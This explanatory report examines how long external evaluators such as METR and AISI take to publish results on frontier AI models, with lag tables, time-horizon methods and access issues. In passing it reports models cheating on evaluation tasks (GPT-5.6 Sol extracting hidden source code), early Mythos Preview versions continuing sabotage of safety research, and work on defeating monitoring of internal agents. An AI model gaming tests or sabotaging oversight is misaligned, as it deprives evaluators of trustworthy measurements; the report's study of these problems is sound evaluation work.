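# Measurement Lag and Access Limits in the External Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

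## The dates in a model's life and the organisations that measure it

External evaluation of frontier AI models is testing by organisations that did not build them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it. External evaluators test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. Some are government institutes, and others are non-profit research groups or specialist firms.

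Developers also test their own models, and usually publish the results in a document called a system card on the day a model comes out. Outside results provide a check on those claims and make it easier to compare models from rival companies. Many outside results are published only weeks or months after a model's release, and some models never receive an outside evaluation. How late a result is depends on which of the model's several dates one counts from.

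### From checkpoint to published result

In the usual order, the dates are these:

1. A usable checkpoint exists. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from a given point in training. Developers save many of them, and the first that can do useful work may differ a good deal from the version that customers eventually get.
2. Internal deployment begins: the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model.
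3. Outside testers get access. This opens the access window, the period in which an evaluator can use the model before its release.
4. The developer announces the model.
5. Limited release: selected customers or partners can use it.
6. Public release: the general public, or any paying customer, can use it for the first time.
7. An external evaluator publishes a result.

In practice, models do not always follow this order. Announcement and public release often fall on the same day, many models have no limited release, and an evaluator with early access can finish its report before public release.

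Three intervals follow from the dates.

- Measurement lag = date of the external result − date of public release
- Internal lead time = date of public release − date of first internal use
- Total delay = measurement lag + internal lead time = date of the external result − date of first internal use

Suppose a developer's staff start using a model on 1 March, the company releases it on 1 May, and an evaluator publishes a result on 22 May. The internal lead time is 61 days, the measurement lag is 21 days, and the total delay is 82 days. If the evaluator had published on release day, the lag would be zero, but the developer would still have used the model for 61 days before anyone else could read an outside measurement of it. The lag is negative if the evaluator publishes before the release. The total delay does not depend on the release date, so it can be calculated even for a model that the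 developer never releases.

Each evaluator has its own lag for each model, so a model's lag means little unless the reader knows which evaluator produced the result and what it measured.

### Who the evaluators are

METR, a non-profit in California, measures how well models carry out long technical tasks without human help, and studies whether developers could lose control of them. It tests models before and after release. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists since March 2023, it wrote 12 in partnership with a developer and the other three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access and usage credits.

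Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release for dangerous capabilities, including helping with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's two kinds of cyber test: capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack through dozens of linked steps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, focuses on national-security risks. It tests American models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and has tested Chinese models after release.

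Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. It does much of this work before a model's release, at the developer's invitation. SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, measures how much practical help a model can give with virology and other hazardous biology. It tests unreleased models for developers and also runs its question sets on public ones.

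Epoch AI and ARC Prize mostly evaluate models from the release date onwards, though both sometimes get access earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and collects scores from other sources to track long-term trends. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, which people can solve without special knowledge and which a model cannot answer from memory.

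### The time horizon and the Epoch index

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model is expected to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most of them sets the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to the task's length. The curve uses the logarithm of that length, as Epoch AI notes in *METR Time Horizons*, so an increase from one hour to two counts as much as an increase from four to eight.

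One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · log₂(h/t)))

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. Take an invented model with h = 120 minutes and k = 1. Its predicted success rate is 50% on two-hour tasks, 73% on one-hour tasks, 88% on half-hour tasks and 27% on four-hour tasks. The same curve crosses 80% at about 46 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon.

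A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, though people often read it as the time a model can work alone. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

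The doubling time is how long the best measured horizon takes to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current task suite, put it at 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days with the older suite.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability on the same scale. The method can score a model without results from every benchmark, but the error bars are wider when there are few results.

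### Three depths of access

What an evaluator can measure depends partly on its access to the model. With black-box access, it can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer does. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the raw reasoning text a model writes before it answers, which developers often withhold or summarise. White-box access includes the weights (the numbers set during training) and the activations (the values the network computes as it runs).

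Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR grey-box access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), letting it use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning.

### One model's timeline

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, has an unusually full public record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the date internal use began. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the date of the limited release and announces a programme that provides the model to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. METR keeps a dated log of its time-horizon results. The remaining dates come from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) and Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

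| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after first internal use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not public | A usable checkpoint exists | – | – |
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff | 0 | Anthropic |
| March, days not public | METR tests an early version | 5 to 35 | The Decoder |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Many partner organisations are already using the model | – | Anthropic |
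| 7 April | Announcement, system card and limited release | 42 | Anthropic |
| 14 April at the latest | AISI publishes its first cyber results | 49 at most | Willison |
| 8 May | METR publishes a time horizon | 73 | METR |
| 13 May | AISI publishes results for a newer checkpoint | 78 | Shah |
| None | Public release | – | Anthropic |

Strictly, Mythos Preview has no measurement lag and no internal lead time, because Anthropic never planned to make it generally available. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would follow. Measured from the limited release instead, the lag was 31 days for METR's result and at most seven for AISI's first result. These figures need the label "from limited release" so that readers don't compare them with lags for models that anyone could use. The total delay can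 be calculated without a substitute date, and was 73 days for METR and at most 49 for AISI.

The system card already contained findings from outside testers, most of them unnamed, on cyberattacks, automated research and misaligned behaviour. If a summary in the developer's own document counts as an external result, the total delay falls to 42 days. Reasons to exclude it are that Anthropic decided what the document contained and that readers often cannot tell which organisation did the work. This report dates a result from the evaluator's own publication.

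The version tested matters as much as the date. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for a model it lists as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", and the estimate applies to that checkpoint. The estimate is also rough. According to The Decoder, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes this early checkpoint from the "April" version that the partners received, and judges the April version much stronger at cyber tasks. AISI's two sets of results are consistent with this judgement. In the first, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems. In the second, a newer checkpoint completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts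 and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Epoch AI attributes the industrial result to the April version, so AISI's results for the version that partners had came out 36 days after the limited release, although AISI had published its first results within a week.

Early checkpoints do not always look weaker or safer than later ones. Outside testers gave two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview the record of a task in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. Anthropic reports that the earlier version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, also received only a previous version, and Anthropic wrote that it regretted being unable to provide the final one.

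Several dates in this history remain private. Anthropic has not said when the first usable checkpoint existed. Widespread internal use began on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. A smaller group may have used the model earlier, so the total delays above are minimums. METR's testing window was in March, but its first and last days are not public. Anthropic says that Epoch AI and government organisations also tested the model, but does not say when they got it, so an outsider cannot work out how long they had.

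## How long after release results appear, and what the delay hides

METR's measurement lag for a model is the number of days from the model's public release to its date in METR's time-horizon log. For the 15 results in the table below, which METR published between March 2025 and November 2026, the lag ranges from 0 to 78 days, with a median of 25. These figures understate the wait because they exclude models METR had not measured.

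### METR's lags since March 2025

Fourteen of the result dates come from METR's log, and the release dates are the dates of the developers' announcements. The fifteenth result date comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the older suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

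| Model | Developer | Public release | METR result | Lag in days | Partnership report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 6 Mar 2025 | 45 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 4 Apr 2025 | 39 | Yes |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 Jul 2025 | 20 Jul 2025 | 11 | No |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 (as logged) | 0 (corrected) | Yes |
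| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 13 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 | No |
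| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | from 3 Sep 2026 | 20 Nov 2026 | 78 at most | Unclear |

The GPT-6 Astra row is the least certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI released the model to selected organisations on 3 September and to paying customers over the following days, so the true lag is probably a few days less than 78. OpenAI had already replaced the model by the time METR published, having launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

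A "yes" in the last column means that METR wrote an evaluation report on the model in partnership with its developer. The four models with such a report have lags of 0, 0, 0 and 39 days. The ten without one have a median lag of 30.5 days, and none has a lag under 11. Developers choose which models to open to METR, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the same gap appears among OpenAI's models. METR had results on release day for all three OpenAI models with a partnership report. It took 55, 15 and 36 days for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, which had none. Early access seems to account for most of the difference, though the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 39 days despite a partnership.

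A lag of zero also depends on counting from release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so people had been discussing the model for almost four months before METR's figure came out. Counting from the announcement has a different problem, because the version OpenAI showed in December appears to have been different from the one METR tested.

### Errors and gaps in the log

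METR published the log's page on 6 February 2026, so it must have filled in the earlier dates afterwards or copied them from elsewhere, and several of them look wrong.

GPT-5's log date is one day before its release. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public, so the table counts this lag as zero. The log date for Claude Opus 4.1 is 6 August 2025, a day after its release, although METR seems to have announced the figure weeks later. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also have one-day lags. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so either METR had early access to these three models or the dates are wrong. The table leaves them out because including them would lower the median from 25 days to 15 on the basis of doubtful dates.

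The table also omits the 27 June 2025 entry for "DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen models" because it doesn't give the versions, so there is no clear release date to count from.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears in the log twice, on 19 November 2025 and 3 February 2026. The second entry is probably a new estimate on the current task suite. When METR introduced that suite at the end of January, its table of estimates listed a horizon of 173 minutes for the model on the old suite and no figure for the new one. Calculating the lag from the later entry by mistake gives 76 days instead of zero.

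Some results are missing from the log. METR's own table lists old-suite horizons of 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and 75 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4, but the log has no entry for either model. It also has no entry for a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although tdko, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, noted that METR had "finally" tested it and put its horizon at 39 minutes.

The log's dates for some other results match METR's newsletter, which reported the Claude 3.7 results on 4 April 2025 and the o3 and o4-mini results on 16 April. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches the 289 minutes in METR's table for the old suite. For a new count, the date of METR's own announcement is a better choice than the log's date, which can be used when there was no announcement.

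### Models with no result yet

On 13 August 2026, METR's page listed three recent models that had no time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3. Anthropic and OpenAI had released their models in April, at least 105 days earlier, which is longer than any completed lag in the table.

If a model has no published results on the day of the count, its lag is at least the time since release, but the final length is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Dropping censored models biases the estimated lag downwards, because the models with the longest lags are the most likely to still lack results. Recording the days elapsed so far as the lag is also wrong, because it treats an unfinished wait as finished.

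By 13 August, the table had 14 finished lags, with a median of 20 days. The three unmeasured models had already waited longer than most of the measured ones, so they can go at the top of the ranking even though their final lags are unknown. Including them raises the median to 36 days. This is probably still too low, because METR described the three as "some" of the recent models without a horizon.

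This shortcut fails when some unmeasured models are very new. The standard tool is then the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It gives the share of models still unmeasured after t days as

S(t) = product over all result days tᵢ ≤ t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where dᵢ is the number of models that get a result tᵢ days after release, and nᵢ is the number still unmeasured and under observation just before that point.

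The log can be used to make this estimate for a past date and compare it with what happened next. By 1 January 2026, the developers had released ten of the models in the table. Eight had results, with lags of 0, 0, 0, 11, 13, 25, 39 and 45 days. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, still had no results after 21 and 44 days.

- The three results at day 0 leave 70% of the models unmeasured.
- The results at days 11 and 13 bring this down to 60% and then 50%.
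- GPT-5.2 drops out of the count at day 21, because nobody on 1 January could know what would happen to it later. Four models remain under observation.
- The result at day 25 removes one of those four, so the share becomes 50% × 3/4 = 37.5%.

An estimated 37.5% of models have no result 30 days after release. Counting only the eight models that already had results gives 25%. In the end, METR took more than 30 days for four of the ten models, or 40%.

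Kaplan-Meier assumes that models still without results are like the others and will eventually get them. But some never will. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases entirely. Developers also withdraw old models. When METR moved to its current suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the rest were no longer publicly available. A model withdrawn before anyone tests it may have no measurable lag.

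The 20 November 2026 update added results, so anyone repeating the count has to check that update for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 before treating those models as still censored.

A model can also have one kind of result and lack another. GPT-5.5 had a METR result on the expenditure horizon while its time horizon was still missing. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a human would get the same improvement for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

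OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. METR (2026) published its pre-deployment evaluation on 26 June, including three estimates of the time horizon. The model often cheated on the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and the estimate depends on how one scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
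| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A lag table should give June as the date of METR's report on the model, but mark the model's time horizon as censored.

METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. METR assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and the capability testing used five tasks. The lag for that judgement is zero, but the summary doesn't give a time horizon that could be added to METR's trend line. A lag table that covers several evaluators or measures therefore needs a column for what each result measured.

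### Faster and slower evaluators

ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release it and 78 days before METR's update. ARC Prize's puzzles are a fixed test with automatic scoring, so an evaluator with early access can publish results on the day of release.

Epoch AI can test a new model within a day of its release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and by the next day Hong had tried it on real tasks from Epoch's own work, alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 already topped the Epoch Capabilities Index.

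A fast overall score may not answer the question that a slower test addresses. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. Software makes up much of METR's task suite, so someone guessing how Astra's time horizon compared with Fable 5.1's would have ranked the two models differently using the overall score than using the software score.

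Epoch AI also publishes time horizons, but it takes them directly from METR's analysis. They can't appear earlier than METR's, and a horizon that appears on both sites is a single measurement.

Studies with human participants take much longer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measures how much faster people work with one model than with another, which no time horizon can measure. METR published it on 30 November 2026, 298 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had by then released Fable 5.2, so the results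 were about models that were no longer the newest.

### From days of delay to capability

If the best time horizon doubles every D days, then over a lag of L days it grows by a factor of

F = 2^(L/D)

F is the factor by which the best horizon at the frontier should have grown, on trend, between the tested model's release and the day METR publishes its result. The tested model's own abilities do not change during this lag. With a doubling time of 120 days, a lag of 77 days gives F = 2^(77/120) = 1.56, and a lag of 36 days gives 1.23.

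How much the delay hides depends on the doubling time used. METR's figures on the current suite are 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161), and 196 days for the full series since 2019, which relies on old-suite estimates for the earliest models. Faisal gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days, from the November update.

| Lag | D = 89 days | D = 110 days | D = 120 days | D = 131 days | D = 196 days |
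|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 36 days (GPT-5.4) | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| 77 days (Gemini 3 Pro) | 1.82 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.31 |

These factors are modest for a single model, but they grow when measured by the age of the newest available result on an ordinary day, because readers also wait between results. On 13 August 2026, the newest publicly released model in METR's log was GPT-5.4, which had been out for 161 days. At a 120-day doubling time, the frontier would have advanced by a factor of 2.5 since its release. The factor would be 3.5 at an 89-day doubling time and 1.8 at 196 days. Claude Mythos Preview had a later entry, but only for an early checkpoint of a model with a limited release.

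Internal use lengthens the delay further. The total delay replaces L in an estimate of how far a developer may have got since its staff first used a model. METR's total delay for Mythos Preview was at least 73 days, which gives a factor of about 1.5.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but progress comes in steps, when developers release models. METR published the horizon of GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, 55 days after the model's release. For that delay, the formula gives F = 1.37 with a doubling time of 120 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the next day, and METR later put its horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026). In another month the frontier might not move at all, so F is an average over many releases and a poor forecast for any one of them.

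Measurement error is often larger than the effect of the delay. Lee notes that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower bound, which corresponds to about 15 months of progress at a 120-day doubling time. Reporting the result on release day would not have narrowed the interval. David Rein of METR wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

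Changes of method can also mislead a reader who compares an old figure for one model with a new figure for another, sometimes by more than the delay does. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals about 39 days of progress at a 120-day doubling time, slightly more than the whole lag for GPT-5.4. The move to the current task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, about as much as the frontier would gain during Gemini 3 Pro's 77-day lag.

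The factor also applies only to the kind of task METR measures. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. At an 80% success rate, the length of task its models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The November update offers similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A factor of 1.56 for a 77-day lag is therefore probably too high for work that is hard to check.

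### Why late results do not bend the trend

METR plots each model's horizon against its public release date, not the date of the test or of publication, so a late result still lands in the right place on the chart. Gemini 3 Pro's point, for example, appeared in February 2026 but sits at November 2025. Until a late point is added, the end of the chart is incomplete, and the fitted doubling time may change when it appears. After that, the lag no longer affects the estimate.

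If METR never measures the strongest models of some period, the best measured time horizon for that period stays too low.

The internal lead time can distort the trend even if every model gets a result on release day. The calculation that follows is this report's own arithmetic and not a finding by METR. Suppose that the best horizon doubles every D months when one dates models by first internal use:

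H(s) = H₀ · 2^(s/D)

where s is the date of first internal use. The public release comes at t = s + λ, where λ is the lead time. If λ is constant, then s = t − λ, and

H = H₀ · 2^((t − λ)/D)

A constant lead time λ shifts the line to the right by λ without changing its slope. If the true doubling time is four months and λ is three months, a chart by release date still shows a doubling every four months, but it shows each level three months late. The best model inside the developer therefore has a horizon 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68 times that of the best public one.

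If the delay between a model's first internal use and its release changes over time, so does the growth rate estimated from release dates. Suppose a developer's staff first use one model on 1 January 2025, and it is released one month later, on 1 February. They first use a second model on 1 January 2026, and it is released four months later, on 1 May. If the horizon truly doubles every four months, it doubles three times in the 12 months between first uses, making the second model's horizon eight times as long. But the releases are 15 months apart, so someone who sees only the release dates concludes that the horizon doubles every five months.

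In general, if the lead time grows by g months for every month of internal progress, the apparent doubling time is

D′ = D · (1 + g)

Here g = 3/12 = 0.25, so D′ = 4 × 1.25 = 5 months. If the lead time instead shrank from four months to one over the same year, g would be −0.25 and the apparent doubling time would be three months. Progress would look faster even though the developer was only releasing its models sooner. When a lead time stops growing, the apparent doubling time falls from five months back to four, which an outsider may also mistake for an acceleration.

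A distortion of this size would be hard to detect in METR's data, because doubling times of four months (about 122 days) and five months (about 152 days) both lie within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. Lead times that vary from model to model without a steady drift distort the trend less. If the true doubling time is four months, a model released a month later than usual has a horizon about 16% below the trend for its release date, but such deviations mostly average out over many models.

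Checking for drift requires dates of first internal use, which developers seldom give, though Anthropic gave one for Mythos Preview. Some evidence suggests that public models give an incomplete picture of one developer's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration, 1.9 times, is higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7 because it includes unreleased models.

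## Why a result takes weeks or months

According to METR, a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The model's attempts at the tasks should take only about a day. METR spends most of the remaining time preparing the model, fixing what breaks and checking how the model got its results. Among the models METR tested without a partnership, the shortest lags were 11 to 15 days, roughly what we would expect if METR started on release day. The longer lags, of up to 77 days, probably include time when METR was waiting for something or busy with other work.

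### The evaluation step by step

Staff first connect the model to METR's systems and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they also set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, METR must find a hosting company that runs it correctly and reliably and stores no data it receives. A developer can shorten this step. For example, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for outside assessors testing GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR's report on that model lists what OpenAI provided.

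The next step is elicitation. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. The options include general scaffolds such as ReAct and Triframe, and developers' own products such as Claude Code and Codex. Staff then adjust the scaffold to remove spurious failures, such as those that occur when the model writes commands in a format the scaffold can't read. The final score comes from a separate, larger test set, so METR doesn't tune the scaffold on the tasks it uses for scoring. Elicitation takes longer if the model works badly with the existing scaffolds. One sign of this problem is that METR used a different scaffold for the developer's previous model.

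METR then starts six independent runs on each task in the test set, about 1,000 in all. Six runs on all 228 tasks would make 1,368, while leaving out the 66 shortest tasks would give 972. In its post on the March 2026 correction, METR says it typically makes eight attempts. Each run ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The runs would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. Outsiders rarely hear about restarts, but METR publishes its raw data, so readers can count the attempts and look for missing tasks.

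After the runs, METR looks for cheating and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The more often a model cheats, the more runs they have to read. Readers may notice the cheating problem when METR gives several estimates for one model.

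The last step is the statistical analysis. METR fits the success curve, then refits it many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, which gives a confidence interval. According to a METR note on the limits of the time horizon, the full analysis takes about 300,000 fits. Computers do the fitting, and the delay comes when the result depends heavily on choices that people have to defend. A long gap between testing and publication may be a sign of such a delay. For Claude Mythos Preview, the gap was at least 38 days.

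### When a model cheats

METR's check for cheating determined what it could report about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours and differ only in how METR scored the cheating.

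When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Leaving out such attempts removed all of METR's data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative. As a result, the interval around the 71-hour estimate extends past five years of full-time work. Extra runs might not help, because the model could cheat again. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, but changing them would make the result harder to compare with earlier models' results.

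METR considered none of the three estimates robust, so it based its conclusion about risk on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. From these, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. In a report that OpenAI reviewed before publication, it concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This approach let METR publish a judgement without waiting for a robust horizon estimate, but the judgement relies partly on the developer's own scores. It also relies on the trend, and an outside evaluation should be able to detect a sudden departure from that trend.

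### Choosing models and getting access to them

METR cannot test every model. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it in April 2026 as a 30-person organisation. It tends to prioritise evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, but also tests some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

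METR's other work may explain some of the gaps. Its *Featured Research* lists five reports on work with developers between March and mid-August 2026. Two were reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, one described attempts to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the other two were the Frontier Risk Report and the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same months, METR added three models to its time-horizon log. Different people may have done the two kinds of work, but METR has so few staff that both probably drew on some of the same people's time.

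An evaluator also needs an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the model. If a developer launches a model only in a chat app, METR can't make 1,000 automated attempts until the API opens or the developer grants it separate access. Records of measurement lag should therefore include the API's opening date as well as the public release date, so that readers don't mistake a delay caused by the developer for slow work by the evaluator.

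METR needs a host that keeps no data because only 34 of its 228 tasks are public. If a host stored the private tasks, they could end up in a future model's training data, and a high score might then reflect memory. Readers can check when a host with a no-retention policy first offered a given open-weight model.

High scores on public tasks can raise doubts about whether a model was trained on them, even when the scores are legitimate. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on several public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On one, its success rate was 100%, compared with 0% for Opus 4.5. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR considers the scores legitimate, partly because Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

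The last outside cause is METR's publication policy. METR waits to publish a result until the model is public, though it made an exception for Mythos Preview, and until it has an estimate it can stand behind. The second condition has no time limit, so a model may never get a result.

### When the tasks become too easy

A test suite is saturated when the best models can do nearly all of its tasks. This has a worse effect on a time horizon than on an ordinary test score, and the reason lies in how METR fits the curve. It looks for the horizon h and the slope that maximise

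log L = Σ wᵢ · [sᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ)]

where sᵢ is the share of attempts at task i that succeeded, pᵢ is the success rate the curve predicts for that task, and wᵢ is a weight that limits the influence of groups of similar tasks. Suppose a model succeeds every time, so that every sᵢ is 1. The second term disappears, leaving the sum of wᵢ · log pᵢ. Raising h raises every pᵢ, so a longer horizon always fits better and no finite horizon is best. Real models do fail some tasks, which gives the curve something to fit, but near saturation the estimate depends on a handful of failures.

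The intervals widen as this happens. METR's note on limitations says the intervals have historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20 hours.

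The same problem appears in a rougher exercise from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers questions the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. On the short-answer tasks, the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. The model had not changed, so the original suite had too few hard tasks to give a meaningful horizon.

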